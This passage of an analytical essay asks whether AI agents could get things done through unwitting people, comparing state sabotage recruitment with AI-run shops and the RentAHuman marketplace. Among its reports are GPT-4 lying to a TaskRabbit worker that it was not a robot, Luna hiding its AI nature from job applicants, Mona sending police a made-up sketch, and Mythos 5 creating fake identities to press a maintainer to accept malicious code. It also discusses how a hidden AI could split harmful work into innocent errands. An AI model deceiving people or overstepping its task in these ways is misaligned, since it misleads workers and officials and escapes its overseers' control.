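These figures imply that about four plots in five went ahead, which is probably too high. The researchers thought the true number of foiled plots was significantly higher, since intelligence services do not always announce them. "Carried out" also covers some very easy work, such as graffiti, and does not mean the principal was satisfied. The Leyton fire went ahead, but Wagner still complained about it. In Lithuania in September 2024, two pairs of recruits separately tried to burn equipment at a company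 that supplies Ukraine's army, and the second pair could not get it to light.

ICCT found that most recruits who travelled to another country for a job were paid only a few hundred euros. According to the British radio station Fosse 107, a separate study, *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, put typical payments at hundreds to thousands of euros and described the recruits as "agents for a day". Nearly all of the 172 perpetrators wanted the money, including most of those who sympathised with Russia.

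ICCT has patchier evidence on what the recruits knew. Eleven were under 18, and recruiters often did not tell these teenagers or the other young recruits who the client was. In one case, handlers who wanted a house attacked lied to members of a racist group about who lived there. Another 26 recruits were "believers" who held clear pro-Kremlin views and, with one exception, knew whom they were serving. ICCT counts Earl's group among the believers, which is doubtful because the court accepted that four of the five men had not known of Russia's involvement until after the fire. The judge also thought that Earl's enthusiasm might have been role play, and that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed".

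Nobody can calculate an arrest rate from the dataset, because an incident usually enters it after investigators have found someone to blame. German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but police seldom identify the culprits in such cases, so hired saboteurs may escape more often than the number of trials would indicate.

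### Managing strangers from a distance

Russia's recruits were far less dependable than North Korea's, and the type of work explains much of the difference. A laptop farmer does a dull job at home and would lose income by stopping. An arsonist does one dangerous job and then has no further reason to be loyal, and he has several people to blame if he isn't paid. The broadcaster LBC reported that a court heard the Leyton arsonists were "amateurs" who had acted for money they never received.

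Distance also made it hard for the employer to judge its recruits. Earl exaggerated his contacts and experience to the handlers, and some of their replies suggest that they realised this. Evans claimed that he had been deceiving Earl about the Mayfair job, and the judge accepted that Reeves might have been doing the same in the hope of getting his fee for the first job. If both men were deceiving him, Earl was reporting progress on a plan that its main recruits did not intend to carry out. A recruiter who sees only messages would have little evidence of this until the job was due.

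Video can partly make up for this, and Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl. In Lithuania, however, the network sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. Sending someone is expensive compared with what the recruits are paid, and it means trusting another stranger.

Russia relied less on strangers for harder jobs. ICCT found that recruits who believed in the cause received more money, often several thousand euros, probably because they were prepared to attempt more sophisticated attacks. One of three men who blew up a railway line in Poland in November 2025 reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence. Eleven Serbs who had travelled around Europe staging provocations had reportedly trained in Serbia with a twelfth man. Khan's network similarly gave recognisable nuclear work to people who already knew what it was for. An anonymous employer can evidently get simple tasks done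 for little money, but there is much less evidence that it can get difficult ones done.

### The people behind the accounts

Earl knew whom he was serving, as Tahir and Tinner did in Khan's network, but unlike those old associates of Khan, he had met his handlers online, about nine months before the fire. He supplied contacts they lacked. Mensah got the offer from someone he knew from college, so he did not have to trust a foreign stranger.

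An AI system could in principle take the handlers' place, since Earl saw only their text on a phone. The judge described such accounts as proxies for those who wish to undermine Britain's security, and despite the name Privet Bot, nothing in her remarks suggests that software wrote the messages. But Earl had no means of telling, and he does not seem to have cared. Someone who takes a job through RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can hire people, at least has a hint that the client may not be human. Earl's recruitment was not unusual. Reporters showed officials from five European security agencies a conversation between Privet Bot and a supposed recruit, and four of them said it closely resembled real cases, according to OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, an investigation by a network of journalists.

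State money mattered less than one might expect. A payment of €5,000 does not require a state's budget, and North Korea's scheme paid its American helpers out of the salaries it collected. The state mostly supplied staff, including trained IT specialists and their supervisors. According to *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026), the US Treasury imposed sanctions in October 2026 on Kim Ki Hyok, who leads a group of these workers in Russia and makes sure that they meet their earnings targets. The Treasury also named two Russians whom it accuses of laundering about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency.

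AI could replace some of these people more easily than others. Gerut reports that the IT workers already use it to manage a dozen or more false personas at once. AI agents can now also do much of the programming the employers were paying for. The launderers would be harder to replace because they have to turn cryptocurrency into money that people can spend. AI could not replace Chapman, who provided an address and physical labor.

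The handlers' greatest advantage was that British and American police could not arrest them in Moscow or Pyongyang, so Russia and North Korea could replace any recruit they lost. ICCT reports that the sabotage campaign has not abated despite the arrests. An AI system would not have this protection while it ran on computers whose owners would cooperate with the police. The owners could read its messages and switch it off, but they or the police would first have to learn that the orders had come from it. In London, detectives learned who had ordered the warehouse fire only after it had happened, when they had Earl's phone.

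## AI agents that run shops, hire staff and buy stock

People wrote the messages that recruited Chapman and Earl, but software has been writing to hired workers since at least 2023. That year, OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-4 model described a safety test from before the model's release. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked half-jokingly whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that poor eyesight made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle.

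GPT-4 had a great deal of human help. The researchers, whose group later became METR, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website themselves because the model could not use a browser. They had also told it to write out its reasoning, which included a plan to hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done alone. It is also dated, since current agents can browse, telephone and pay without a human operator. The worker's position has changed less. The worker was right to ask whether the client was a robot, but had no way to check the answer.

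### The vending machine at Anthropic

In spring 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers.

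None of the people around Claudius was an unwitting intermediary. Its customers were Anthropic employees, and staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Its email tool could not reach the outside world, and messages meant for wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent was therefore the one misled about whom it was dealing with, and the experiment tested its business sense more than its ability to deal with strangers.

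Its business sense was poor. It found suppliers of unusual goods quickly, but for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs, then wrote that it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. Errors like these would be dangerous for a principal that wanted to stay hidden, because a supplier who noticed one would have good reason to ask questions.

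By the end of the year, the agent was much better at honest trade. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which the agent ran on newer models, had a working web browser and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business had grown to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare.

Claudius still needed a lot of human support. Anthropic gave it no means of payment, so that a person would check every purchase. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. It was also ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids.

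Claudius was also easy to deceive. One employee persuaded it, without any evidence, that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to retake control. When Anthropic lent the agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, it gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. An agent this trusting would make a poor principal because the people it hired could cheat it, as Earl's recruits may have cheated him.

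A test in 2026 had a more mixed result. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference, and then tried to break it. Vendo refused to obtain firearms and rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded some purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

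Karnofsky's argument relies on software being able to handle far more correspondence than a person can. Vendo's trouble suggests that there is also a limit to how much a single agent can handle, though its owner could run several agents.

### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop, with outside suppliers and paid employees. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna's instructions were to open a store and make a profit. The rent is $7,500 a month, and the company obtained the permits itself, according to Accounting Today.

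Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. It chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It commissioned a mural and, according to AI Directory, found contractors for painting and furniture through the review site Yelp. It advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people full time.

Luna did not tell the applicants that it was an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's own launch post, reports that Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. By the company's account, this was the agent's choice. The applicants knew the work and the pay and were mistaken only about who was interviewing them, so they were much less ignorant than the Malaysian machinists. But Luna kept quiet for the same reason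 a hidden buyer would, because it expected to lose someone's cooperation if it told the truth.

The two people it hired did find out, because the shop, Andon Market, advertises that an AI runs it. Its website describes it as "AI-owned" and carries a message from "Luna, Owner". Legally, the AI is not the owner. Andon Labs holds the lease and formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

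Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, dates from 13 days into the experiment. It mentions deals with local artists, a book club and "vendors who ghost me", meaning suppliers who stopped replying. The post doesn't explain why they stopped, and they may have disliked dealing with software or may just have been busy. Accounts of hidden buyers nearly always leave out suppliers who stop replying.

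### How much the agent managed

SFist (2026) reported that Luna got the shop ready for its opening day but scheduled nobody to work that day. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, although the shop was in San Francisco.

The clerks made up for some of Luna's other mistakes. They greet customers and restock the shelves, while Luna handles inventory, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an interview with one clerk, Felix, who sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because that would leave the shop floor unattended. In photographs of the floor, Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He called Luna a "decent manager" but said it was "almost like I'm running the store".

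Felix can overrule a bad instruction because he knows what a shop is for and can see what is happening in it. A principal that hid its purpose from its workers would lose much of this help, because they could not tell which of its orders were mistakes.

News reports in August 2026 that Luna had fired an employee overstated its role. Stan explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, lost track of it, and since then had only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

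The shop has not made a profit. It had lost around $13,000 by April, and in September an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. Its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The founders never expected the shop to make much money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in it beyond marketing the startup.

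Profit is also a poor measure of whether software can get things done through people. Luna stocked the wrong goods for its customers, but at its request tradesmen decorated the shop, suppliers delivered stock and two people came to work. Khan's and Asahara's buyers needed the same kinds of cooperation but did not need customers.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs repeated the experiment in Sweden the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. The company again signed the lease, according to lukaspetersson's post *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. Andon Labs also supplied a budget of $21,000.

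Mona handled the formalities fairly well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up the electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It also advertised jobs on LinkedIn, screened applicants and interviewed them by phone. The café later passed an inspection by Swedish labour inspectors, according to Lichtenberg.

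Mona's orders were much worse. It bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and named it the "Hall of Shame", according to the company's account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once, since Mona had no record of an old order once it dropped out of that text.

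For the outdoor seating permit, Mona sent the Swedish police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* treats this as more serious than the eggs because it used up the time of officials outside the experiment. It is also a small example of an agent giving a public authority false information when it lacked accurate information. Nobody has suggested that Mona meant to deceive the police, but an official who relied on the sketch would still have been misled.

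By early May the café had taken about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026). In November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026).

### What needed a legal person

Ordinarily, only a legal person (a human or a registered body such as a company) can sign a lease or employ someone. In both businesses, the agents did some of the work and the company that owned them did the rest.

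| Step | The agents | Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the San Francisco shop's decor and hours | Signed both leases |
| Permits | Obtained the café's outdoor seating permit | Obtained the San Francisco shop's permits |
| Money | Set prices and spent the budget | Supplied the budgets and the San Francisco shop's card |
| Suppliers | Found them, opened trade accounts, placed orders | Presumably was the legal customer |
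| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Formally employed the San Francisco workers |
| Dismissal | Recommended it when prompted | Prompted it, reviewed it and carried it out |

Neither agent is reported to have opened a bank account. Luna had a corporate card, so the account behind it presumably belonged to the company.

Even the steps that the agents completed alone depended on this backing. A wholesaler who looked into the café would have found a real company with premises and money, so Mona did not need to invent one. GAO's investigators, by contrast, had to create companies before anyone would deal with them, and North Korea's IT workers had to borrow or steal Americans' identities. An AI system without a cooperative owner would face the same problem. It could find workers easily enough, for example through RentAHuman, but a landlord or bank would still want to know who the customer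 was. A company without human owners might solve this problem, if the law allowed one.

An AI system needs a person or company to let it act under their name, which is a real obstacle. In the San Francisco shop, a company did this knowingly, but the contractors and suppliers did not have to know they were dealing with an AI. The obstacle is therefore smaller than the claim that AI needs willing humans suggests.

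### People who had not agreed to help

Anthropic's employees enjoyed teasing Claudius, and Andon Labs wanted its agents to get far enough to be worth studying. Outsiders don't have these reasons to deal with an agent, so it would have to persuade or deceive them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in nearly 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. AI models changed people's views on political issues more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had spent hours practising against the AI. In the experiment closest to getting someone to act, a Claude model and 18 professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while the fundraisers raised them by about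 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it gave. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants largely could not tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as persuasive.

These results are only loosely relevant to suppliers. Giving up part of a small bonus is a far smaller step than breaking an export law. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations, whereas a sales manager can ignore a long email. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and after four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation decision. Fading influence would be a problem for a principal that needed a helper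 for years, as North Korea needed Chapman, but it would hardly matter for a single purchase.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has documented an AI model's attempt to manipulate someone who had not volunteered. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project that anyone can contribute to. It created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused. In 122 runs of the test across several models, the institute found 10 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

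The refusal is evidence for the safeguard claim, but the case was favourable because a maintainer can read the code and judge it regardless of who sent it. GAO's sellers had to judge a customer from documents, and the Malaysian machinists could examine every part without learning what it was for. False identities are likely to work better on people who cannot tell from the request itself that something is wrong.

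The test conditions also limit what the results show. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was running without its usual safeguards against cyber misuse and that the institute had deliberately given it internet access. But nobody had told the model to deceive the maintainer. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the institute said it had not previously seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

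The UK AI Security Institute also advised readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Constellation Research. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour may not be typical of AI agents in general, because 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions the institute counted came from Mythos 5 and the other two came from an OpenAI model that was also running without its safeguards against cyber misuse.

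### Whose aim the agents served

Neither Luna nor Mona was a principal, because the aims they served were not their own. Andon Labs chose the goal, paid for everything and could end either experiment. The instruction to make a profit served a further purpose, which co-founder Axel Backlund described in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* as understanding how AI models behave in situations that will become common. In the Malaysian case, Luna's counterpart would be Tahir, who found the factory and placed the order on someone else's behalf.

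The model that made the fake accounts came a little closer. People had set its task but had not asked for the deception, and it chose its own means of seeking the maintainer's approval. But it was still working on the institute's challenge, and nothing suggests that it had a lasting aim of its own.

The shops are better evidence about the people an AI system tries to hire. If a system with a private aim had been in Luna's place, the job applicants and contractors would have received much the same phone calls and emails and had no more reason to refuse. Andon Labs was far better placed to notice a change, because it could read the agent's records and controlled the money, but it still had to choose to look. For months it did not correct Luna's neglect of its attendance policy, although that may have been part of the experiment.

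Andon Labs does not regard human supervision as a lasting safeguard. The company writes on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and describes its work on other ways to control autonomous organisations. Slashdot reported that in September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, a version of its platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with access to email, phone and banking. The owners of those businesses will supply the money and legal identity, as Andon Labs did, but they may be less interested in monitoring how the agents use them.

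## RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, was designed for AI agents, unlike the job sites for human employers where Andon Labs' agents looked for staff. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, runs it from San Francisco with a team of three, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, the startup investor that backs the company.

A job begins when a client, either a person or an AI agent, posts a "bounty" that specifies the task, place, pay and required proof, such as a photograph. People nearby apply, and the client chooses one or lets an AI agent choose, according to RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*. The worker does the job and submits the proof. The site holds the payment in escrow until the client approves the work. According to *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an attorney's article in JURIST,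 an AI agent can post the task, pick the worker and pay. A job can therefore go from posting to payment without anyone except the worker looking at it.

Many of the jobs are odd. Semafor reported that in the first weeks one client offered $30 an hour for someone to count pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

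### Sign-ups and finished jobs

The company's published figures mostly count sign-ups. About two weeks after the launch, it reported 539,000 registered workers. By July it claimed more than 776,000, according to JURIST, and in early December its home page listed more than 787,000 profiles. If these figures all measure the same thing, about two-thirds of the workers joined in the first two weeks and very few have joined since July. Some of them never meant to make a living there. The attorney who wrote the JURIST article, for example, signed up mostly out of curiosity and learned from the site that its bounties were not available in Iran.

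The home page does not show how many jobs have been completed. Y Combinator's profile lists monthly recurring revenue of $20,000 after two weeks, but recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, so it is a poor measure of how much work people did.

The number of jobs on the site is easy to misread. Semafor repeated a WIRED report that the site had more than 11,000 job ads. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public posting on 20 February and found 303. The home page advertised 12,049 bounties that day. One posting can be for hundreds of workers, and the 303 postings together offered exactly 12,049 places. WIRED's figure probably counted places too.

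The number of these places that workers filled is less clear, because the paper's figures conflict. According to the text, 295 of the 303 postings (97.4 per cent) were filled or partly filled. That cannot be right, because the paper also lists 168 postings as open and 50 as cancelled, which leaves only 85. The 295 is almost certainly a number of places, since 194 of them came from nine postings. On that reading, workers had filled 2.4 per cent of the places, but a table in the paper gives the rate as 0.8 per cent, or about 100 places. The paper also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. Whichever figures are right, the site had matched at most a few hundred people with work.

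Clients had marked 37 postings as completed, but 35 of these had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients were getting work without paying for it. To see what a worker experiences, one of them applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application or paid. A single test cannot show how common this is, and some clients may have closed postings they no longer needed.

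### What the postings asked for

The 303 postings dated from 5 to 20 February and covered 46 countries. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. Surprisingly little of the work was physical. The paper counts 14 postings that required someone to be in a particular place and reports their share as 8.3 per cent, which is a percentage of the 168 open postings rather than of all 303.

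The two researchers separately judged whether each posting was a security concern. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the 24 postings on which they differed and treated a posting as harmless if they still could not agree. They then sorted all the postings judged to be security concerns into six classes.

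| Type of abuse | Postings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with accounts and credentials | 8 | $13 |
| Standing in for another person | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 |
| Buying social media attention | 5 | $1 |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

Most of the abusive work was priced below $25. The paper's summary gives $25 as the median price for the six kinds of abuse, but that is the median for every posting on the site.

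The classes add up to 35 postings, two of which may have been counted twice, but elsewhere the paper refers to 51 abusive postings without explaining the difference. Depending on the count, between 11 and 17 per cent of the postings were abusive. Earlier research cited in the paper put the share at about 30 per cent on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for human clients, so RentAHuman does not seem to have had an unusually high share of abuse. People were hiring strangers for dubious online work long before AI agents could.

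Some of the worrying postings also look fairly innocent. Seven of the 12 in the information class came from an automated system that asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. In another posting, an agent called Clawdia asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its own user, David, in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper by Krook (2026), includes the full text. Mehta and Deshkumar call this posting a complete route from software to the physical world.

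Other postings are harder to excuse. One asked workers to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person. Another offered $60 an hour to someone who would attend job interviews and daily meetings as somebody else. North Korean IT workers also hold jobs under other people's names, though nothing links this client to North Korea. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that anyone was moderating the site, although a few simple screening rules would have caught the abuse they found.

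### A script, an assistant or an autonomous agent?

Clients sent 99 of the 303 postings (32.7 per cent) through channels designed for software. Of these, 52 came through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The other 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. Mehta and Deshkumar could tell the channels apart because the site gives each kind of account its own type of identifier.

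A posting sent by software need not come from an autonomous AI. Someone can write a short script that submits fifty identical jobs without AI, or ask an AI assistant to post a job whose wording they have approved. In both cases a person has decided what to ask for. The count can also miss automated postings, because an agent that uses an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor. The researchers therefore describe 32.7 per cent as a lower bound on automated posting, but the share posted by autonomous AI could have been far smaller.

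There is good evidence that software sent many of these postings. About 42 per cent of them appeared within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17 per cent of postings made through the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. One system told workers to send their results to an address that points to the worker's own computer. The results could not have reached the client, so presumably nobody had checked the instructions.

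None of this shows who chose the goal. For example, an account named Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body," and received 31 applications. An agent may have come up with the idea, or its owner may have thought it would be funny.

Automated demand was also concentrated, with five accounts responsible for 49 of the 99 postings. The share of postings sent by software fell to about 24 per cent after the launch week.

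A later count suggests that AI clients are still a minority. *Hire a human*, an article in El País (Pérez Colomé, 2026), reports an analysis of 779 listings by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of these, 676 (87 per cent) were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". YeckehZaare warned that the labels cannot be verified from the public data.

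The labels were unreliable in February, when 300 of the 303 postings were labelled "human", including nearly all of those sent by software. The 87 per cent could therefore include many automated postings. Liteplo told El País that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents", which is better evidence because it conflicts with the site's marketing as a way for AI to hire people. His statement doesn't show how much those people decide for themselves and how much they leave to the agent.

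### What a worker can know about the client

According to Liteplo, clients identify themselves as humans or agents, so a worker relies on the client's honesty to know which one is hiring. Display names are not much help, since the busiest MCP account used three different ones.

A worker can mistake an AI client for a person, or a person for an AI. In October 2026, someone stood in a square in Budapest for two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The client was actually Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist trying out the site, who had offered $70 for the job.

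Knowing whether the client is human would not reveal what the job is for. Another posting offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it, and someone did. The posting gave no reason, and the purpose is still unclear. The Malaysian machinists were given a cover story about the oil and gas industry, but this client did not need one. The job was probably harmless, but the worker had no way to find out.

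JURIST raises the concern that an agent could split a harmful project into many small errands and give each one to a stranger who sees nothing wrong with it. Khan's network also divided its work among workshops, but software could do this much faster and more cheaply. Nobody has documented a project of this kind on RentAHuman.

The author also asks whom a worker could sue for unpaid wages. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the other party to the contract must be the agent's developer, the account owner or the site itself. The site describes agents as "hiring" people, which does not settle which of these it is. In future, there might be no person behind the agent. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen argued in 1986 that nothing in corporate law prevented a company from replacing its staff and managers with machines, buying back its own shares and carrying on without an owner. An AI system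 in charge of such a company would have the legal identity that Luna and Mona had to borrow from Andon Labs.

### When nobody has a guilty mind

To convict someone of most serious crimes, a court must find both a criminal act and a guilty mind. Krook considers what happens when an AI agent arranges a crime through hired workers who do not know about the crime.

Under the innocent agent principle in English law, a person who uses an unknowing helper to commit a crime is guilty as though he had committed it himself, and the helper is innocent. In an old case that Krook cites, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and, unaware of the poison, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

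The principle moves the blame from the intermediary to the principal, so it fails if the law cannot blame the latter. Krook points out that an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind in the legal sense. If neither its user nor developer intended or foresaw the crime, and the worker knew nothing, there may be nobody to convict. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict.

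Suppose a man asks his AI agent to replace a garden gnome he has lost. The agent finds the same model in a photograph of a stranger's garden and pays a worker $15 to collect it, telling her that it belongs to the client. She believes this and takes the gnome. No one is guilty of stealing it, because the worker honestly thought she had permission, the man only asked for a gnome, and the agent's developer never imagined any of this.

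Small changes to the story could make someone guilty of theft. If the man had told his AI agent to take that particular gnome, he would be the thief and the worker would be his innocent agent. If the posting had included instructions to come at three in the morning and keep quiet, and she had deliberately avoided asking why, she would have been wilfully blind and might be guilty too. If the man found out where the gnome had come from and kept it anyway, he would probably be guilty of theft. Whatever happened, the stranger could ask a civil court for the gnome's return without proving that anyone had meant to steal it.

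The same gap can arise with a human assistant. If one had gone to the wrong garden by mistake, nobody would be guilty, and few people would think the law needed changing. Krook's argument is much stronger if the agent's records show that it had recognised the gnome as someone else's. A human assistant who knew that would be guilty of theft, but nobody is guilty when the assistant is an AI agent.

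Krook tries to measure the gap with five scenarios, each involving a user, an AI agent, a developer and a worker. Assessing each party in each scenario gives 20 outcomes. By Krook's count, the party is clearly liable in one, may be liable depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and is not liable in nine. This count overstates the problem, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which Krook does not want to punish anyway. A court also needs only one guilty person, so there is no gap when a user orders a crime, even if the other three parties go free.

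The gap is most serious in the scenarios where an agent goes beyond lawful instructions or where nobody can identify the user. Unidentified users are an old problem. For example, British police never arrested the people behind the Wagner accounts that gave Dylan Earl his orders.

### Who should answer for the agent?

Krook's main remedy is strict liability, which applies without proof of intent or carelessness. Users would be strictly liable for dangers that are common knowledge, much as English law holds the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible for the harm it does. Deliberately bypassing an AI model's safeguards would become an offence. Developers would be strictly liable for dangers to society as a whole, and courts could judge a company by its systems and policies instead of looking for one employee who intended the harm. Workers would have to take reasonable care when dealing with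 AI agents and would also be strictly liable for well-known risks. Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves, partly because a user could start a new copy.

The proposal for users is the easiest to defend. The man in the example chose to use the agent, could have checked what it was doing and ended up with the gnome. But a user may have no reason to think an agent is dangerous until it has done something wrong, a weakness Krook acknowledges when discussing the animal comparison.

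Developers could say the same, but this becomes less convincing as time passes. They can foresee the general kind of crime, even if they may not be able to predict a particular one. Three months after Krook's paper appeared, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Developers can no longer plausibly claim that they couldn't have imagined an agent deceiving strangers.

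The proposal for workers is the weakest. A special duty of care towards AI agents is hard to follow if workers cannot tell whether the client is one. Strict liability would also fall on the people who know least about the purpose of a job, and it might deter them from harmless errands. The judge in the Leyton case gave the arsonists longer sentences for ignoring what might lie behind the job, but they already knew they were committing arson, a warning that someone photographing a shopfront does not have.

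Leaving the law unchanged also has a drawback. Because the law protects a worker who doesn't know what a job is for, she has little legal reason to ask unless the job is openly suspicious.

### Plenty of workers, few AI clients

The best evidence that people are willing to do dubious jobs is how many applied for them. The median posting in February attracted 29 applications, but one that asked for new accounts on other companies' services attracted 87, and the one about login checks attracted 79. The posting for new accounts had 841 views, so about one view in ten led to an application. That is at least as high as the rate for the whole site, which was between 5 and 9 per cent, depending on which of the paper's totals is right.

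The wording of that posting therefore does not seem to have put people off more than usual. Some applicants may not have realised anything was wrong, and others may not have cared. Applying is much easier than doing the work, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many would have gone through with it. They still count against the safeguard claim, which depends on people noticing that something is wrong and refusing the work.

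Demand from AI agents has been much smaller. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services for $5 an hour, but no bots contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job he had tried was advertising for an AI company.

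The site has since gained other uses. Y Combinator's profile of it mentions collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. But Liteplo told El País in October that the jobs were still basic, and Pérez Colomé reports that only about half of them needed a human body. The site has roughly a thousand profiles for every listing that YeckehZaare studied.

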